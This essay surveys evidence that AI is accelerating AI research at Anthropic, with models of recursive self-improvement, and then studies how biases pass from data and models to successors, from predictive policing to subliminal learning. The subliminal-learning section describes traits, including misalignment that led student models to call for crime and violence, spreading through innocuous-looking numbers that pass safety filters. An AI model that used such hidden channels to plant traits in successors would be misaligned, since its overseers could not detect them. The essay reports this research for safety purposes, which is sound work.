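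The share of code is a poor measure of speed. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and according to the filing, the factor was more than 45 in the third quarter. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without measuring their quality. Claude also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have started. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. If the company would never have spent that time on them, the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

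In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research employees also estimated how much AI increased their output. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. One reading of the claim is that AI helps as much as if staff could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely.

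Thomas Kwa of METR started from the amount of code instead. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by a Claude model, rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May. If the models judging the work miss the same faults as the models doing it, these percentages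 could be too high, though this probably cannot explain such steep rises.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing its correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting code must have left a lot of room for improvement, so the result doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. When AlphaEvolve sped up a routine that Google already used to train Gemini, the whole training took only 1 per cent less time.

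Choosing the next step in an investigation is harder to score. In real sessions from January to March 2026, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, for example while working out why a training run kept crashing. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. It judged the model's idea better 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview.

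These percentages overstate the models' advantage over researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the person had gone wrong. On a control set of 127 moments at which the person's next move was strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time, so the judge didn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions. The models' success rate over a whole working day would depend on how often researchers go wrong, which neither set measures. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, since both models were tested on the same moments. But there were only 129 of these, so the 13-point rise is about twice the standard error.

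*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly compared 20 models with human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments for all of them, so differences in programming skill did not affect the results. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt and cost about a thirtieth as much as an average human attempt. The efficiency estimate is imprecise because there were so few problems, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.

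The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores have kept doubling every 14.6 months. So newer models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the best result they can reach isn't improving any faster. The gain in efficiency matters most if a company is short of chips for experiments.

TasteVal supplied the problems, so it did not test whether models can choose good ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and human researchers would agree on an estimated 77 per cent. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025,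 and compared these with what people published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on the concrete approaches. Both tests treat human choices as the right answer, so a model would score lower for a good idea that nobody else had. Still, the results support Anthropic's view that people keep an advantage in choosing problems.

### METR's assessment

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

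The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an earlier estimate of about 1.7, made before METR could include the latest internal models. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on a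 rough doubling, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR also found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

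Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind these figures. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

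The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result. But METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. In a second document published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

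OpenAI has made a similar but vaguer claim. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the company wrote that it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". The article also notes that many observers see a large gap between self-improvement and today's use of coding agents, which carry out requests from engineers who organize, direct and evaluate the work.

### How strong the loop is

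METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. To work out whether such progress could keep accelerating by itself, Cunningham and colleagues ask how strongly each step of the loop affects the next. Acceleration sustains itself if the elasticities, multiplied along each loop and added across loops, come to more than 1. To compare this condition with data, they rearrange it into three terms:

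return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort combines human researchers with the computing power used for experiments and for running AI researchers. If efficiency grows by 1.5 per cent whenever effort grows by 1 per cent, the return is 1.5. The return already accounts for past discoveries making new ones easier or harder to find.

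Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch index. They set the threshold at 15 per cent because, given their estimates of the other terms, the product reaches 1 when each point raises research productivity by that much. They base the 9 per cent figure on speed-ups that AI engineers have reported. At 9 per cent a point, productivity doubles with every eight points of capability, but it would have to double with every five to sustain the acceleration. If the other terms stay the same, the strength of the loop is 9/15, or 0.6.

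Even a loop of this strength can speed up progress a great deal. Suppose a company steadily adds researchers and chips for experiments. Each improvement they make to the algorithms also makes the AI better at research, which leads to a further improvement 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, so progress could settle at 2.5 times the pace the people and chips would achieve without the loop. It would slow down if the company stopped adding them. A loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the pace, so METR's estimate of 1.9 is compatible with a loop well below the threshold, though it doesn't rule out one above it.

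The gap between 9 and 15 per cent is small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows across the whole training process, 3.5-fold a year and tenfold a year. The second growth rate is 1.8 times the first on the logarithmic scale that the model uses. Switching between them would change the return to research by the same factor, if nothing else changed, and a factor of 1.7 is enough to take the loop from 0.6 to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers.

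The 9 per cent figure could be too high if engineers overestimate their speed-up. It could also be too low, because it covers the whole period since coding agents appeared and the return has been rising. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how fast their algorithmic efficiency grows, one of the measurements Cunningham and colleagues most want. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them.

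AI progress might also accelerate only on tasks whose results a computer can easily check. Improving algorithms is often such a task, so this could be enough to drive the loop, but medicine or the wider economy might benefit much less. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, so it is better evidence about the loop than about AI's usefulness in general.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev independently arrives at a similar threshold, using a reproduction number:

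R = χa / σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that reaches the next model, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If a is 2, χ is 0.4 and σ is 1, then R is 0.8, and each gain leads to a smaller one. If the company then streamlines its testing and reviews so that χ rises to 0.6, R becomes 1.2, even though the AI is no more capable.

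A company could therefore cross the threshold by reorganizing its work. At Anthropic, human code review has become a bottleneck, which probably keeps χ down. Removing the bottleneck would speed up research, but people would lose one of the places where they see what Claude is doing.

The formula for R does not include the basic pace of research. A company with plenty of money and chips can make rapid progress with an R below 1, while a loop with an R slightly above 1 may at first grow too slowly for anyone to notice. The speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether a loop is self-amplifying. To find out, researchers would have to measure a, χ and σ over several successive models, because a rising benchmark score cannot separate the three.

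Development time limits how fast a self-amplifying loop can grow. An improvement feeds back only after the company has built it into a successor, tested the successor and put it to work. If this takes time τ, the growth rate of the extra progress from the loop cannot exceed ln R / τ, however many chips the company buys. The same formula gives the growth rate of an epidemic, with the generation time in place of the development cycle. With an R of 1.1, shortening the cycle from six months to one would cut the minimum doubling time from 3.6 years to a little over seven months.

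Laboratories also learn from each other by reading the same papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7, and a gain at either one also leads to a gain 0.4 times as large at the other. If both gain 1 in one round, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next. Together they are above the threshold, although neither is above it alone, so an assessment of only one could miss this. Either could bring the pair back below the threshold by keeping its discoveries secret. Anthropic's redactions may therefore slow the wider loop, though they also make it harder for outsiders to see how fast it is growing.

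### The case against an explosion

The loop may weaken because researchers find the easy improvements first, and faster research uses them up sooner. In Burtsev's reference case, σ starts at 2 and rises as capability approaches a ceiling. If χa stays at 3, R falls from 1.5 at the start to 1 a third of the way to the ceiling, so the loop would stop amplifying itself well before researchers ran out of ideas. Halfway to the ceiling, R would be 0.75.

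But Burtsev's ceiling applies to one way of building AI, and a major advance could raise it. Anthropic replies that it has not yet seen a plateau in any of the capabilities it measures. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Computing power may run short before ideas do, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The effect of adding labour depends on how far it can make up for a shortage of experiments. In a common economic model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, ten times as much labour with the same chips produces about 3.2 times as many discoveries, the square root of ten. If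 every discovery needs a fixed amount of both, the extra labour produces no additional discoveries.

In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to try to determine which case is closer to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. TasteVal suggests that choosing experiments better could ease a shortage of computing power. An AI that needs less than half the computing power to reach the same result in effect more than doubles the supply of chips for that kind of work. AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower.

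If computing power does hold research back, a doubling of overall progress means that AI has sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The estimate has three steps:

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Since computing power did not grow faster than before, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
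2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must have become about four to nine times as fast, the square of the first range.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months of it the speed-up must be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. If the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. But the third step also counts against that extrapolation, because if AI has to speed researchers up more and more just to maintain the doubled pace, it has to speed them up even more for progress to keep accelerating.

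Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to remove nine-tenths of the time the work takes. If the 26 per cent of research work that Claude led in August took no time, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The other 74 per cent would have to go more than seven times as fast for a tenfold speed-up overall. That is possible if Claude also does most of the work on projects that people lead, but it makes a tenfold estimate seem high. The comparison is rough because a share of the work may not equal the same share of the time.

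Anthropic's employees already have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue, and Claude writes code faster than people can comfortably review it. The company can have Claude do more of the slow steps, including review, but in a retrospective test, automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Some steps may stay slow because AI is bad at them. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by about half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. Choosing research problems could be one of these slow steps. Anthropic answers that big ideas such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that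 most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the development while people still set directions and judge results.

Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, argues that progress comes mostly from many small innovations spread across a whole economy, so one project is unlikely to improve itself far beyond everyone else. Anthropic's evidence fits his point about small innovations, since most of the work it describes consists of small fixes and faster routines. But his objection is mainly to one project pulling ahead, and the field as a whole could still accelerate. In Burtsev's model, sharing innovations between laboratories makes this acceleration more likely.

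The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio doubts that any "self" is improving. At Anthropic, a model helps people build a different model, using chips that other companies make. Burtsev's formula allows for this, because it describes the whole system of models, researchers, computers and testing procedures. A chain reaction can also amplify itself without having a self. But Salvaggio's doubt is relevant to control, because the people inside this loop can change what they do, and in 2026 they were still choosing the problems that Claude worked on.

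## How prejudices pass from people to models and from model to model

An AI system that helps train its successor can pass on its prejudices along with its skills. Many of these prejudices come from the people who wrote the text and kept the records that models learn from. Whether a prejudice fades, persists or grows depends on its reproduction number, R, which here is its strength after one round of training divided by its strength before. Even when R is 0.9, about a third of the prejudice remains after ten rounds.

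### Predictive policing in Oakland

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will happen, and police patrol the places it picks. The patrols record the crimes they find, so each forecast helps determine the data behind the next one. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) studied this loop using drug crime records from Oakland, California, and an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest vendors.

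To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's. They estimated that people used drugs at similar rates across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Although the algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, while the two groups used drugs about equally.

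In a second test, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the software sent them, and they fed the extra crimes back into the algorithm each day. The algorithm then assigned a higher and higher probability to most crime happening in the places it had already picked.

These tests show what the algorithm would do with such records, but not what it did in any city. The Markup (2021) notes that the study used no actual PredPol predictions, and that few independent studies exist because vendors have not released their raw data. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol defended its product by saying that it does not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thereby accepted the argument about the data.

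PredPol's founders later studied Los Angeles and reported that people of colour were arrested at about the same overall rate with the software as without it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The software may not have made policing there more biased, but a program that reproduced the officers' existing habits would give the same result.

### Why the record does not correct itself

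*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explains the loop with an urn model, in which drawing a ball changes the urn's contents for the next draw. Suppose two districts, A and B, have equal crime, but the police start with 60 recorded crimes from A and 40 from B. Each day they pick a record at random, put it back, and send a patrol to the district it came from. The patrol finds one crime there and adds it to the records.

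On the first day the patrol goes to A with a probability of 60 per cent, so A gains 0.6 of a record on average. Its expected share the next day is

(60 + 0.6) / (100 + 1) = 60 per cent

and the same calculation applies every day after that. On average, A gets 60 per cent of the patrols for ever, although it has only half the crime. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the police collect it in the same skewed way. The bias has an R of exactly 1.

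In each run, the share drifts for a while and then settles, usually between 50 and 70 per cent. If the police start with only six records from A and four from B, chance matters far more, and B ends up with the larger share about a quarter of the time. The true crime rates don't affect where the share settles, as long as they are equal.

A small difference in crime makes the model less stable. In one case Ensign and colleagues consider, patrols find crime 10 per cent of the time in one district and 11 per cent in the other. A proportionate split of patrols would be about 48 to 52, but in the model the second district eventually gets nearly all of them. This shift takes extremely long when patrols are assigned at random in proportion to each district's records. The second district's records would have to grow about 2,000-fold for its share to rise from a half to two-thirds. Software that always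 picks the places with the highest forecasts would concentrate patrols much sooner. If every patrol went to the district with more records, a district that started with 60 per cent of the records would get all the patrols from the first day, and the other could never catch up.

The remedy is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, and more of them where patrols go more often. With a 60/40 split, the police would keep 40 per cent of the crimes found in A and 60 per cent of those found in B. Each district then adds the same number of records on average, since 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.4 × 0.6 are both 0.24. A's expected share would fall to about 55 per cent after 100 more records and about 51 per cent after 900. In the case of unequal crime, the split would settle near 48 to 52.

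Correcting for the number of patrols works only if a patrol is equally likely to notice a given crime in either district. If officers stop and search more people in A, the correction leaves that bias in place. Crimes that residents report help somewhat, because they don't depend on where patrols go. But residents who distrust the police may report less, as Lum and Isaac point out, so these records can be skewed too.

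### How numbers can carry a love of owls

Language models learn from people's judgements as well as their records. Developers often train them with a reward model, a program that has learned from human ratings which answers people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often score text in African American Language below equivalent text in White Mainstream English. The reward models also steer conversations towards mainstream English, even when the user writes in African American Language. Researchers can detect this bias by comparing the scores of equivalent texts in the two dialects.

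Models can also inherit traits that nobody can see in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave the phenomenon its name, and *Nature* published their full results as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). Their main experiment went as follows:

1. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
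3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation.
4. They trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining answers.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model output "owl" 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Tests with other animals and with trees gave similar results.

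The controls rule out the obvious explanations. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect, so the student wasn't reacting to numbers in general. Numbers from teachers that preferred other animals did not make the student favor owls more either, and often made it favor them less. When the researchers put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training it on them, its preferences did not change. The researchers could not find the trait by reading the numbers, and models they asked to look for it could not reliably find it either.

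The same method also transmitted harmful behaviour. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, a kind of training known to make models behave badly in general. They had it produce numbers and removed 34 with ugly associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10 per cent of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Some of these answers called for crime and violence. Training a student on the misaligned model's solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment.

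A model can pass on a preference for owls through the numbers it writes because it uses the same parameters for everything it does. A change that makes it favour owls also slightly changes those numbers. If a student model starts from the same parameters, the easiest way for it to imitate the numbers may be to make some of the same changes, which also make it favour owls.

Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J describe how much each output responds to each parameter. If the change is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. In the simplest case, where training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, one small step moves the student's parameters by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of that step in the teacher's direction is proportional to

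Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

which cannot be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the training data are about.

The proof assumes that teacher and student start from the same parameters. In a different model, the same change could have a different effect. In the experiments, traits passed between models known to have the same starting point but not between others, except GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly also started from the same parameters. A developer that trains each new version from an old base, using text from the previous version, therefore creates the conditions for subliminal learning. Training a new base from scratch should remove most of the risk from number sequences.

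### Ten generations of models

The proof covers one small step, and the first experiments covered one generation. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (September 2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues followed the owl trait through ten generations. They trained a teacher on 90 short answers that all named the owl, then had it write number sequences. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on those numbers, had that copy write the numbers for the next one, and so on. They ran three of these chains, which are called lineages.

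The first teachers mentioned owls in all their answers to questions about choosing an animal. After one step the figure was 55.6 per cent, and at generation ten it was 21.1 per cent. The original model never mentioned an owl in 300 answers. Owl mentions fell most in the first step, probably because it was the only one in which the training data changed from text about owls to numbers.

Later losses were smaller. On average, each step preserved 86 per cent of the trait between generations one and five, and 93 per cent between generations five and ten. The trait would halve every four or five generations at the first rate and every nine or ten at the second. The experiment was too short to show whether the trait would eventually disappear or level off. Nothing in the procedure favoured owls, so the trait, unlike a replicator under selection, could not regain lost strength.

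Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's internal activity had shifted in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers' activity. By generation ten, the shift in the later layers was still more than half as large as the teacher's, although the student mentioned owls only about a fifth as often as the teacher did.

The difference was greater when the researchers removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, but the internal shift was still there for every question. To check whether the shift mattered, the researchers added a student's shift to the original model's activity. Without a system prompt, that model then mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers. So the students had kept something that could produce the trait, even in a setting where they never showed it.

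The decay rates may not hold for other lineages, because Vo and colleagues chose two of their three teachers for producing plenty of usable numbers. They had trained eight teachers in the same way apart from random choices. All eight always mentioned owls, but the share of each teacher's number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. One teacher answered mostly in words, so its student had little to train on, and that lineage lost the trait.

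### Paraphrases and low-rank training

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary sentences instead of number sequences, which are unusual training data. Teacher models that had a strong preference for a particular animal paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes, and another model checked that the meaning had not changed. When the teacher preferred dolphins, students trained on its paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher did. The effect was 11 points for eagles and only 2 or 3 points for wolves and elephants, and for owls it could have been due to chance.

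A dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased insults such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies", and its student still came to favour dolphins by 18 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no clear effect, so reading about dolphins did not by itself cause the preference. Anyone who inspected this training data for bias would have expected the student to dislike dolphins.

*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that harmless-looking text can also transmit social prejudices. In the largest student model tested, religious bias changed clearly, but gender bias hardly changed. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported more generally that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

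Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. The rank limits the correction's complexity. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, such as 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for owls, and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. This may be because a student with a very simple correction cannot learn the pattern, while one with enough capacity can learn the numbers without the preference behind them.

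Vo and colleagues describe work by Blank and colleagues, who also found the effect reliably only with low-rank training (LoRA). But Blank and colleagues regard this as part of how the effect works, not as a reason to dismiss it. The disagreement is partly about words, because companies do use LoRA, including in services that let customers fine-tune models. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI's service, but its training method isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether those results depend on LoRA. Their proof doesn't require LoRA, but it guarantees only that a tiny training step won't move the student away from the teacher. Any movement towards the teacher might be too small to notice.

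Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13 per cent without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 9 per cent. They conclude that this is an unstable way to pass on a trait. That makes accidental transmission less worrying, but the lineage experiment suggests that a safety test in the wrong context could miss a trait the model still carries.

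### When social bias grows, fades or holds

Researchers like to study a preference for owls because it is harmless and easy to count. Gender bias is harder to measure and changes less consistently over repeated training. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on nearly 28,000 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then had the model write its own biographies and trained it on them, repeating this for five rounds. After each round, they measured how differently the model performed for men and women when identifying a person's profession.

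They produced the new biographies in two ways. In one, the model continued human biographies from their openings, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The general score below is the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which random guessing would score about 25%.

| Round | Gender gap when completing openings | General score | Gender gap when writing from examples | General score |
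|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

When the model completed openings, the gap grew by almost half. Existing stereotypes became stronger, so the model increasingly did better with female nurses than male ones, and better with male professors than female ones. When it wrote from examples, the gap rose and then fell almost to its starting level. But by then the model did no better than guessing on the general test and had become worse at identifying professions, so it had probably lost ability without becoming fairer.

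Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias increases before a model visibly deteriorates. Results from the first round support this, especially with completed openings, where the gap grew and the general score barely moved. In later rounds, the model was also clearly getting worse. The model had only half a billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

Bias may also settle at a level that depends on the model. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a model to write new instructions based on earlier ones, without retraining it. On a measure based on meaning, gender bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in three rounds in a set that started with little bias, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 in a heavily biased set. The researchers suggest that both sets were heading for the model's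 own level, between 0.11 and 0.13. The heavily biased set was still well above that range, so this is partly a guess about later rounds.

A simpler measure was the number of stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations. By this measure, the least biased set became 71 per cent more biased, and the most biased set hardly changed. On both measures, fairly clean data became more biased because the model added its own bias as it wrote. Adding gender-swapped versions of instructions, such as ones about male nurses, worked better, reducing the bias of a classifier trained on the results by 91 per cent on average.

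How a model learns from its predecessor also matters. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, superstition and contempt for people. When a fresh copy imitated the previous model's output in each round, the trait usually held steady or faded. In experiments with free-form documents, it grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also fragile, since in one set-up superstition grew from 24 starting examples but faded from 26. When a trait grew, the writing usually deteriorated, and one model eventually produced little except lucky emojis.

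Traits grew reliably under a different procedure, direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In each round, Roe and colleagues rewarded answers like the latest model's, penalized answers like the original model's, and continued training the same model. A model trained to imitate the previous one tends to fall a little short of it, while this procedure keeps pushing the model away from the original. When they went back to the original model before each round, the growth mostly stopped.

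This fits the results for gender bias, which was usually worse when training continued from the previous model than when it started again from an earlier one. It also suggests that flattery in commercial systems could increase with every update if users prefer answers that agree with them and a company keeps training the same model on their ratings. A reward model that gives lower scores to African American Language might likewise increase bias against the dialect with repeated training, although Mire and colleagues did not test this.

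Dialects can also disappear without anyone penalizing them. Suppose one text in a thousand contains a certain dialect word, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes a thousand new texts. The chance that none of them contains the word is 37 per cent. In that case, a successor trained only on those texts would never see the word and could not pass it on. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026) points out that rare words and constructions are often what make a dialect distinctive.

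*Position* (2026), a paper on communities whose languages have little text online, raises the same concern about the viewpoints of marginalized groups. It also notes that filters meant to remove machine-written text may remove authentic but unusual writing. The best-supported remedy is to keep enough human-written text in the training data. Earlier studies cited by Proskurina and colleagues found that this can prevent or reduce such loss.

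### Would a smarter successor be less prejudiced?

All these models copied their teachers without considering whether they should. A more intelligent successor might notice an inherited prejudice and reject it, since many prejudices are mistaken beliefs that good reasoning can correct. A statistician who knew how many patrols went to each district would see that a patrol finds as much crime in B as in A, so the 60/40 record would not mislead her. A highly capable AI system should reach the same conclusion, provided it has the patrol numbers.

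Some philosophers think reasoning improves values as well as beliefs. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer compared reasoning to an escalator that can take people further than they meant to go. He argued that once people start justifying their conduct to others in impartial terms, they find it increasingly hard to explain why outsiders should count for less. If Singer is right about reasoning in general, an AI system that reasons better than people might end up less prejudiced than the people who trained it.

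The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that nobody can rely on this. His orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at working out how to achieve goals. A system with a great deal of this skill could pursue a goal that people find senseless or cruel.

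Predictive policing shows how that could happen without malice. Suppose a company rewards its software for predicting where police will record crime. The 60/40 forecast is then correct, because that is where the patrols will go. A smarter system might detect that the two districts have equal crime and still give the same forecast. Lum and Isaac describe such software as "predicting future policing, not future crime", and greater intelligence would only make its predictions of policing more accurate.

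I think better reasoning will correct a prejudice only if the prejudice is a mistaken belief, the system has evidence from outside the loop, and being right about it helps the system achieve its goals. Evidence can't correct a love of owls, for example, because that is a preference rather than a mistaken belief. A prejudice that is part of the system's goal is even harder to remove, because the system, like the Gödel machine, will judge any proposed change by that goal.

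Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. Language models learn from text that contains arguments against prejudice as well as prejudices, and training could make them take those arguments seriously. Critics can also reply that a system that never questions its goals isn't fully intelligent, but this only redefines "intelligent". Developers would still have to find out whether their system questions its goals and whether people would be happy with its answers.

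Making models worse at inheriting traits would not be enough, because it would weaken good traits along with bad ones. The proof by Cloud and colleagues applies equally to a teacher that has learned to love owls, despise people or tell the truth. If honesty faded over generations as the owl trait did, the tenth generation would show it only about a fifth as often as the first teacher. Developers want successors to keep the honesty and lose the contempt, so someone has to decide which traits to keep and then test for each of them, including in settings where a model might not show it.

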